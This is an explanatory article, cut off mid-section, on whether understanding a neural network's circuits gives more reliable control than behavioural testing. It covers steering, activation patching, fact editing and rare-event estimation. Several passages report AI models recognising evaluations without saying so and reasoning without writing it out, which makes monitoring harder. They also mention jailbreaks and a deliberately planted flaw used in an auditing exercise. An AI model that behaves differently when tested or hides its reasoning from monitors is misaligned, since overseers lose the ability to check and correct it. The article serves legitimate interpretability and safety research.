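# Does understanding a neural network's circuits give more reliable control than testing its behaviour?

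## The claim, the interventions and the tests of reliability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside a neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers look for the parts of a network that matter to a given behaviour and how those parts combine to produce an output. They first studied image classifiers and then, from about 2021, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, lists monitoring, controlling and predicting AI systems among the field's uses.

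The claim is that someone who understands the mechanism behind a behaviour can edit, steer or monitor it more reliably than someone working from the outside. Working from the outside means behavioural testing, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, followed by a repair if the tests reveal a problem. The usual repairs are to rewrite the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour its developers want. Neither requires knowledge of the mechanism. Both take fairly little effort and often work, so they are the natural behavioural baseline that an internal method must beat to be worth using.

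### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in:

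h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each token has its own running vector h, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working on one token weighs the earlier tokens and copies information from the ones it weighs most heavily. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

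A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally. The network usually represents it as a direction in activation space, and the further the activations point along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

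Finding features is harder than the example suggests, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. A popular tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, used this method to find more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

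### Five interventions

Ablation is the simplest intervention. A researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model answers "Austin" to the Dallas question and "Sacramento" to the same question about Oakland. The researcher runs the Oakland prompt again, but at one layer overwrites the stream at the word "Oakland" with the stream at "Dallas" from the other run. Let d be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The effect of the patch is then

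(d patched − d Oakland) / (d Dallas − d Oakland)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it switched the answer over completely. With made-up values of −4 for Oakland, +4 for Dallas and +2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Most of the information that decides the answer therefore passes through that spot. Ablation and patching are the workhorses of localisation, the search for the layers, components or directions on which a behaviour depends.

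Steering changes the stream while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

Here v is a direction and α is a number that sets the strength. The easiest way to get v is to take the average activations on prompts that involve a concept and subtract the average on prompts that don't. A negative α suppresses the concept. Anthropic used a related method to make "Golden Gate Claude". It amplified a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

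Removing a direction takes out whatever amount of it the stream contains. If r is a vector of length 1, the amount is the dot product r·h, and

h becomes h − (r·h)r

Steering with a negative α subtracts the same quantity from every state, including states that had none of the concept, which removal leaves unchanged.

A weight edit, finally, changes the model's parameters for good. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying an input vector x by a matrix of weights W. A rank-one edit adds to W the simplest non-zero matrix there is, the product of a column vector u and a row vector wᵀ:

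W becomes W + uwᵀ, so the output Wx becomes Wx + (w·x)u

The edit therefore adds u to the output, scaled by w·x, which measures how well the input x matches w. When w·x is zero, the output doesn't change. Methods for rewriting a single stored fact use this by choosing a w that matches the subject of the fact and little else.

### A worked example

For a layer that computes Wx, removing a direction from the output while the model runs is equivalent to making a rank-one edit to the layer's weights. If the direction is a unit vector r, the output after removal is Wx − (r·Wx)r, which equals (W − r(rᵀW))x. The matrix r(rᵀW) is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

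A two-dimensional example is enough to check it. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), let the direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the input be x = (2, 1).

The layer's ordinary output is Wx = (4, 7). Its component along r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Removing the direction gives (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

The weight edit uses rᵀW = (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (3, 2). The matrix to subtract from W has rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6), so the new matrix has rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). Applied to x = (2, 1), the new matrix gives (−0.8, 0.6), as before. The input (2, −3) gives (−4, 3) under both the old and new weights, because 3 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = 0.

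In a real transformer, if the layer also adds a constant vector (a bias), the direction has to be removed from that too. Every layer writes to the residual stream, so keeping the direction out of the stream altogether means editing every matrix that writes there, including the one that first turns tokens into vectors. Steering can also be made permanent, because adding the same αv to a layer's output on every input is equivalent to changing its bias. Whether a method acts on activations or on weights is therefore a poor guide to how deep an understanding it rests on. The difference is mostly convenience, since an operator can switch steering on for some conversations and off for others, while an edited model stays edited when somebody copies it.

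### Why look inside at all?

Behavioural tests have a statistical limit. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. After a thousand such tests the bound is 0.3%, and a failure rate that high would mean 3,000 failures a day for a model handling a million conversations daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

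Even that holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. Users trying to break a model do not pick their prompts at random, and Amodei points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden answers) is by trial and error. He hopes that seeing inside the model would let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

The bound also assumes that the model treats a test like any other input. Amodei compares looking for deceit through outward behaviour to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but shouldn't be relied on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised an evaluation without mentioning it.

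Amodei instead wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training, and scan it again. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He acknowledges that identifying features and circuits does not by itself reduce any risk. His main evidence of practical use was one exercise in which a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it, some of them with interpretability tools.

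### The case against

A month later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published a rebuttal, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce the behaviour. Meteorologists, for example, study the weather without tracking molecules. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if so short a description captured the model, nobody would have needed such a large model. The summary will leave out the long tail of unusual cases, where the danger tends to lie.

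This is a strong argument against full understanding, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour at a time, since a short account of how a model decides to refuse a request need not compress everything else the model can do. But the point about odd cases does weaken the claim about reliability, because internal methods are supposed to reach the inputs that testing misses. An explanation that covers only typical inputs misses the same cases as the tests, and may leave people more confident than the tests would.

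In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the premise that networks are too tangled to read. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and cleaner modern architectures, but he calls his view a working hypothesis. The audits are preliminary, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Even if the percentages are right, they would not settle the argument with Hendrycks and Hiscott, because a person can know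 what each of a million neurons responds to and still be unable to say what they will do together on a new input.

Some of the most telling doubts have come from people who spent years on the project. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of the ambitious programme, including their own work, and give technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations with a persistent error. Later components compensate for an ablated one (self-repair), which makes the results of ablation harder to interpret. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, so a single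 pass through the network explains less and less of what they do.

The team now starts from a concrete task with a measurable result and tries the simplest method first, such as a prompt or a steering vector. It turns to more elaborate methods only if that fails. The policy grew out of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Neel Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, however, the autoencoders do worse than plain steering vectors and linear probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations). Nanda's team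 does not say that reverse-engineering should stop, but regards it as one bet among several and wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

Anthropic has moved some way in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team had historically focused primarily on fully understanding neural networks, but that over the past year it has shifted its emphasis to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. With Amodei's target year of 2027 less than a month away, the team is working on narrower problems than a general scan, such as tracing the causes of particular incidents and catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

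Yet Lindsey's reasons for the change are a stronger case for looking inside the network than Amodei could make in 2025. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only the text will miss more. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both stepped back from the idea that useful control has to wait for a complete account of the network.

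### Access is not understanding

The first example in Nanda and colleagues' post is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. The method that worked best was to subtract a vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers needed access to the model's activations but very little understanding of its circuits. Nobody had traced how the model detects a test or which later components use that information.

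The debate often confuses access to a model's internals with understanding its mechanisms. Anyone with the weights can record activations on two sets of prompts, take the difference and add it back in, or train a probe on labelled examples. Understanding a mechanism also requires knowing which components write the direction into the residual stream, which ones read it, and under what conditions they do so. Localisation falls between the two because it finds where in the network a behaviour is produced without explaining how the computation there works.

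Hendrycks and Hiscott agree with Nanda's team here, despite the title of their essay. They favour representation engineering, which finds and manipulates patterns of activity across many neurons, and so uses a model's internals as freely as circuit analysis does. They object to bottom-up explanation. A steering vector that beats prompting is therefore good evidence for internal methods but rather weak evidence for the value of understanding circuits.

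The boundary can shift as tools improve. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons in open-weight models by what makes them fire and what they add to the residual stream. This knowledge of what the neurons do took the place of labelled examples and further training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

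### Five questions for any intervention

A demonstration that a method changed a model's behaviour once, on the prompts used to develop it, says little about control. Five questions bring out how much more there is to it:

1. Does the intervention work on held-out inputs, ones that played no part in designing it?
2. Does it spare other behaviour?
3. Does it survive changes of wording or context, and further training of the model?
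4. Could its effect have been predicted beforehand?
5. Does it beat a behavioural baseline?

Held-out inputs matter because patterns inside a network can be accidents of the data. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most strongly activated a certain neuron had an obvious common theme. On a different dataset, the theme disappeared and other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most strongly. The 3/n bound applies here too, so a steering vector that works on all 300 fresh prompts may still fail on 1% of prompts like them. Only a sound argument about the mechanism could justify a stronger claim.

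A side effect is a change that the intervention was not meant to make, as in Golden Gate Claude. Side effects are hard to avoid. A rank-one edit, for example, alters the output for every input that has any overlap with w. In the worked example above, the output stayed the same only for multiples of (2, −3). Researchers therefore have to test closely related inputs, where an overlap is likely, as well as general abilities.

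On robustness to context, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite DeepMind's 2023 work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of effort, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Further training may also undo an edit or leave an old steering vector pointing the wrong way.

The value of understanding a circuit should be clearest in prediction, since trial and error can also find an intervention that works. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to represent "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The connections to later features explained why. The second feature fed into others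 concerned with hex codes, the six-character labels for colours in web pages. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five such look-alikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the members of each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446, barely better than chance, when given the usual descriptions of each feature (the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes). Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. The sample is small, and Anthropic presents the result as the sort one would share at a lab meeting. Still, it is direct evidence that knowing the surrounding circuit helps predict an intervention's effect, though not yet by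 much.

Internal methods have failed the comparison with a baseline more often than any other test. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that when DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline. Comparing an internal method with prompting and fine-tuning tests whether examining the model's internals was worthwhile. To find out whether the circuit analysis added anything, a researcher also has to compare it with a quickly built probe or steering vector, and put as much effort into tuning that rival as into the favoured method.

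## Small networks and circuits traced by hand

Understanding a mechanism should be most likely to give reliable control in networks small enough to understand almost completely. The best-known example of such a network is a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out from its weights how it gets the answer. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later stopped pursuing this kind of complete account for large models.

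### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like moving a hand around a clock face with 113 marks. The network does this with sines and cosines, on five clock faces at once. Each face has its own frequency k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52), and moving by one mark turns the hand through the angle w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the computation runs as follows:

1. The embedding, the matrix that first turns tokens into vectors, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
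2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this takes only multiplication by fixed weights.

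The network then adds the five cosines for each candidate c, and the total sets that candidate's logit. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For 60 + 70, the right answer is 17, so the candidate 25 is off by 8. At k = 14, a difference of 8 marks turns the hand through almost exactly one full circle, so 25 scores 0.998. At k = 35, 25 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

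Regular waves in the weights and activations suggested this account, and Nanda and colleagues used ablations to check it. They measured the loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the right answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. On this account, only ten directions in the MLP matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, without changing the network's accuracy.

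Networks rarely improve when researchers delete what their explanation leaves out, and such an improvement is good evidence that the deleted parts were noise.

The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that behavioural testing missed. The network first memorised its training examples and kept failing on new pairs for thousands of further passes through the data, until its performance on them abruptly improved. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit forming from about pass 1,400, some 8,000 passes before the test results improved. However, they had taken the five frequencies from the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the abrupt improvement would come.

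The account held for other primes and for networks with more layers, but not for every network that can do modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how later researchers found that different training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Anyone relying on the explanation therefore has to check it again for each network.

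### From a mechanism to a guarantee

With only 12,769 possible inputs, a tester can try them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation could replace this check when there are too many inputs to try. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually dominates.

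Checking every input gives the exact accuracy, but for a list of four numbers it means running the model on about 16.8 million sequences. Each extra number multiplies that total by 64, so four was the longest list the researchers could feasibly check this way.

A proof based on the mechanism needs to check fewer cases. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. Gross and colleagues used this to show that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that mix them. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. An even shorter proof also uses the way attention grows with the size of the number, which lets the researchers treat many small numbers as a group.

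| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The true accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantee drops because the shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations. A proof must hold for every possible combination of the resulting errors, so Gross and colleagues have to assume the most harmful one. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. When the errors pass through several successive matrices, the worst case grows much faster.

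One simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, accounts for nearly all of how the head assigns attention. Yet even in such a small network, when the researchers approximated each underlying matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a network. The mechanism still mattered, because the closer the attention came to the simple pattern, the tighter the bound was for a proof of the same length.

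Random testing would have been more useful for most practical purposes. A few thousand random inputs are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy exceeds 99%. The proof establishes a weaker claim with certainty, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a network large enough to be useful.

### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on proofs, has since tried to reason from a network's mechanism without requiring certainty. In its estimates, ARC assumes that the unexplained parts of a network are independent of each other unless someone can point to structure that connects them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophic output that requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ inputs to find a case.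 If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, about three million inputs are enough to estimate each probability, and multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophic output.

ARC conjectures that, with suitable information about a network's structure, an estimate of this kind can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC does not expect people to be able to read that information, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. This approach avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to short summaries, but it does not aim for human understanding.

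Sampling is weakest for rare outputs, because of the 3/n bound. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would get the highest logit. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran each network about 4.3 billion times, but they limited each estimation method to the computation of 65,536 runs, too few to expect the event to occur in ordinary sampling.

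Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples from those, and corrects for the bias this introduces. Activation extrapolation doesn't search for such inputs. Its best version splits the final activations from each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines every first part with every second, turning n runs into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. They remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling needs inputs that trigger the output, and sometimes nobody can find any. For example, if a network computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input that gives a chosen output would be practically impossible, but estimating how often that output occurs would be easy.

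Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method moves through the space of final activations in stages, each closer to the rare output. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they might be in a safety audit, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate.

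Both of these activation-based methods fit a statistical description to the activations just before the output, without tracing a circuit. Their success is therefore evidence that access to a network's internals is useful, not that understanding them is.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, came closer to reasoning from the weights alone. They studied MLPs with random weights, using an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any input. The algorithm tracks the averages and correlations of the neurons, along with finer measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. The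 advantage was especially useful for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

Sampling did better than the algorithm in the networks with eight hidden layers once the algorithm tracked its finest terms. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has seriously optimised them. The larger limitation is that random networks are untrained, and training can create the kind of fine structure that the algorithm leaves out.

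Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how hard trained networks are to analyse. Several of them have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 directly from the weights, with far less computation than sampling would need. For one with 32 parameters and three numbers, they roughly matched sampling. For one with 432 parameters and ten numbers, they worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do, and used the idea to design a somewhat larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time, against 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not use this knowledge to produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling, and they would regard doing so as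 a major breakthrough.

So people can understand a network well enough to build a better one without being able to predict how often the original fails. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it in an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". For now, sampling is the better way to estimate how often a trained network does something, unless the event is too rare to appear in the sample.

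### A circuit in GPT-2

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI trained on ordinary text and released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Among these later heads are the name-mover heads, which then copy "Mary", the name they still attend to.

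Researchers test such a circuit in isolation by replacing the output of every other head with its output on a corrupted prompt, then subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives a difference of 3.55 for the whole model, −3.55 for the corrupted one and 4.11 for Wang's circuit. On the scale used earlier for activation patching, the circuit recovers (4.11 + 3.55)/7.10, or 108%, of the behaviour. Because the circuit outperforms the full model, some of the heads it omits must favour the wrong name, and an account without them is incomplete. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the full model got 79.7% of such prompts right, and knowing how the circuit reaches the right name is not enough to predict which prompts the model will get wrong.

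Later researchers changed the prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared sentences that begin "Mary and John" with ones that begin "John and Mary". The answer is the same, and earlier work had treated the two as one task, but the circuits differed subtly. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) repeated the indirect object as well, so that both names occurred twice. A rule that suppresses the repeated name should then fail, but the model still performed the task, using the same heads and some additional connections. This is more encouraging for localisation than for prediction, because the parts that Wang's team had found still mattered on new inputs, but anyone who trusted the published description of the algorithm would have expected the model to fail.

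A circuit's faithfulness percentage depends on how researchers remove the rest of the network. They can replace a head's output with zero, an average, noise, or its output on another prompt. They can do this at every token or only at some, and can remove whole heads or single connections between them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices and finds that no two of the earlier studies it compares made all six in the same way. These choices affect what the test measures. Setting a head's output to zero can put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, whereas using an average keeps whatever the prompts have in common. A circuit that is "90% faithful" in one paper may therefore score quite differently under another paper's test.

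Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make such results comparable by fixing the test for four tasks and five models. One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding the circuit for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on the benchmark, explains that each method is scored on how faithful its circuits are across a range of sizes, so it cannot win by including most of the network. The best results came from attribution, which estimates the effect of patching each connection without patching them one by one, and from methods that learn which connections to keep. Competition entrants improved on these by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contribution varied too much from case to case.

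Researchers therefore no longer need to trace every circuit by hand, but a high score on this part of the benchmark shows only that a method has found the right connections, not that anyone knows what they compute. The other part comes closer to testing that knowledge. A method must find where a model stores a particular quantity, and changing the stored value must change the output as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained for the specific quantity did best on this part, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

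## Rewriting a stored fact

Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a model to correct a few of them is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to rewrite one fact at a time in the weights. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), came from research into how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first traced where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact, then designed ROME to edit the weights there.

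### Where the model recalls a fact

Their tracing method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Instead of swapping one subject for another, it blurs the subject with noise and looks for internal states that can undo the damage. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal state.
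2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then runs normally.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which states matter.

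Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. At the subject's last token, the MLPs had a much larger effect than attention (6.6 points at their peak, against 1.6). When Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped.

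They concluded that when the model processes the last token of a subject, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what it has learned about that subject. Attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new value

ROME edits W, the matrix that turns an MLP's neuron activations into the vector it adds to the residual stream. It treats W as a memory in which the activations are a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, ROME must replace W with a matrix that returns a new value v* for the Space Needle's key k* and keeps the values for other keys as close as possible to the originals.

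They get k* by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over texts that put different random words before the subject. They find v* by gradient descent, searching for an output vector that makes the model say "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower. The edit is then

W becomes W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

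The edit adds a rank-one matrix to W, giving W + uwᵀ, with u = Λ and w = C⁻¹k*. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those keys.

For example, suppose that keys have only two numbers, that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and that k* = (1, 1). Ordinary text then uses the first number much more than the second. A key (a, b) receives a fraction (a + 9b)/10 of the full change, which is 1 for k* and 0.1 for the common key (1, 0). Using k* in place of C⁻¹k* would give both (1, 0) and (0, 1) half the change. With C⁻¹k*, (0, 1) receives 0.9 of it, but ordinary text uses that direction less.

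This method relies only partly on understanding the network. Tracing suggests where to edit, and the formula for the edit comes from treating part of the network as a memory. But gradient descent finds the new value, v*, and nobody has to know what its numbers mean.

### One fact, followed through

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert into GPT-2 XL the false fact that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. The edit changed how the model completed prompts that weren't used to make it. Before the edit, the model continued "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" by mentioning Marie Curie and research on radiation. Afterwards, it had him collaborating with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. Given "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who", the edited model credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

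They also checked a related subject, the physicist Robert Millikan. The unedited model wrongly wrote that Millikan worked in astronomy, and it still did after the ROME edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same sentence changed what the model wrote about Curie just as well, but it also made the model write that Millikan studied the human mind.

To repeat this comparison at scale, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them:

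| Method | New answer preferred | On paraphrases | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. However, the test is lenient, because it counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model doesn't output it.

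Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly the location tracing had identified, and they took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. The same group then developed MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts by spreading the change over several layers. It optimizes the trade-off between storing the new facts and preserving the model's existing knowledge.

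### Tracing did not predict where to edit

Meng's group had found that, on average, tracing effects were large in the middle layers and edits there worked well. If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, then for each individual fact, edits should also work better in the layers with larger tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it already completed correctly.

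For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability a restored state brings back:

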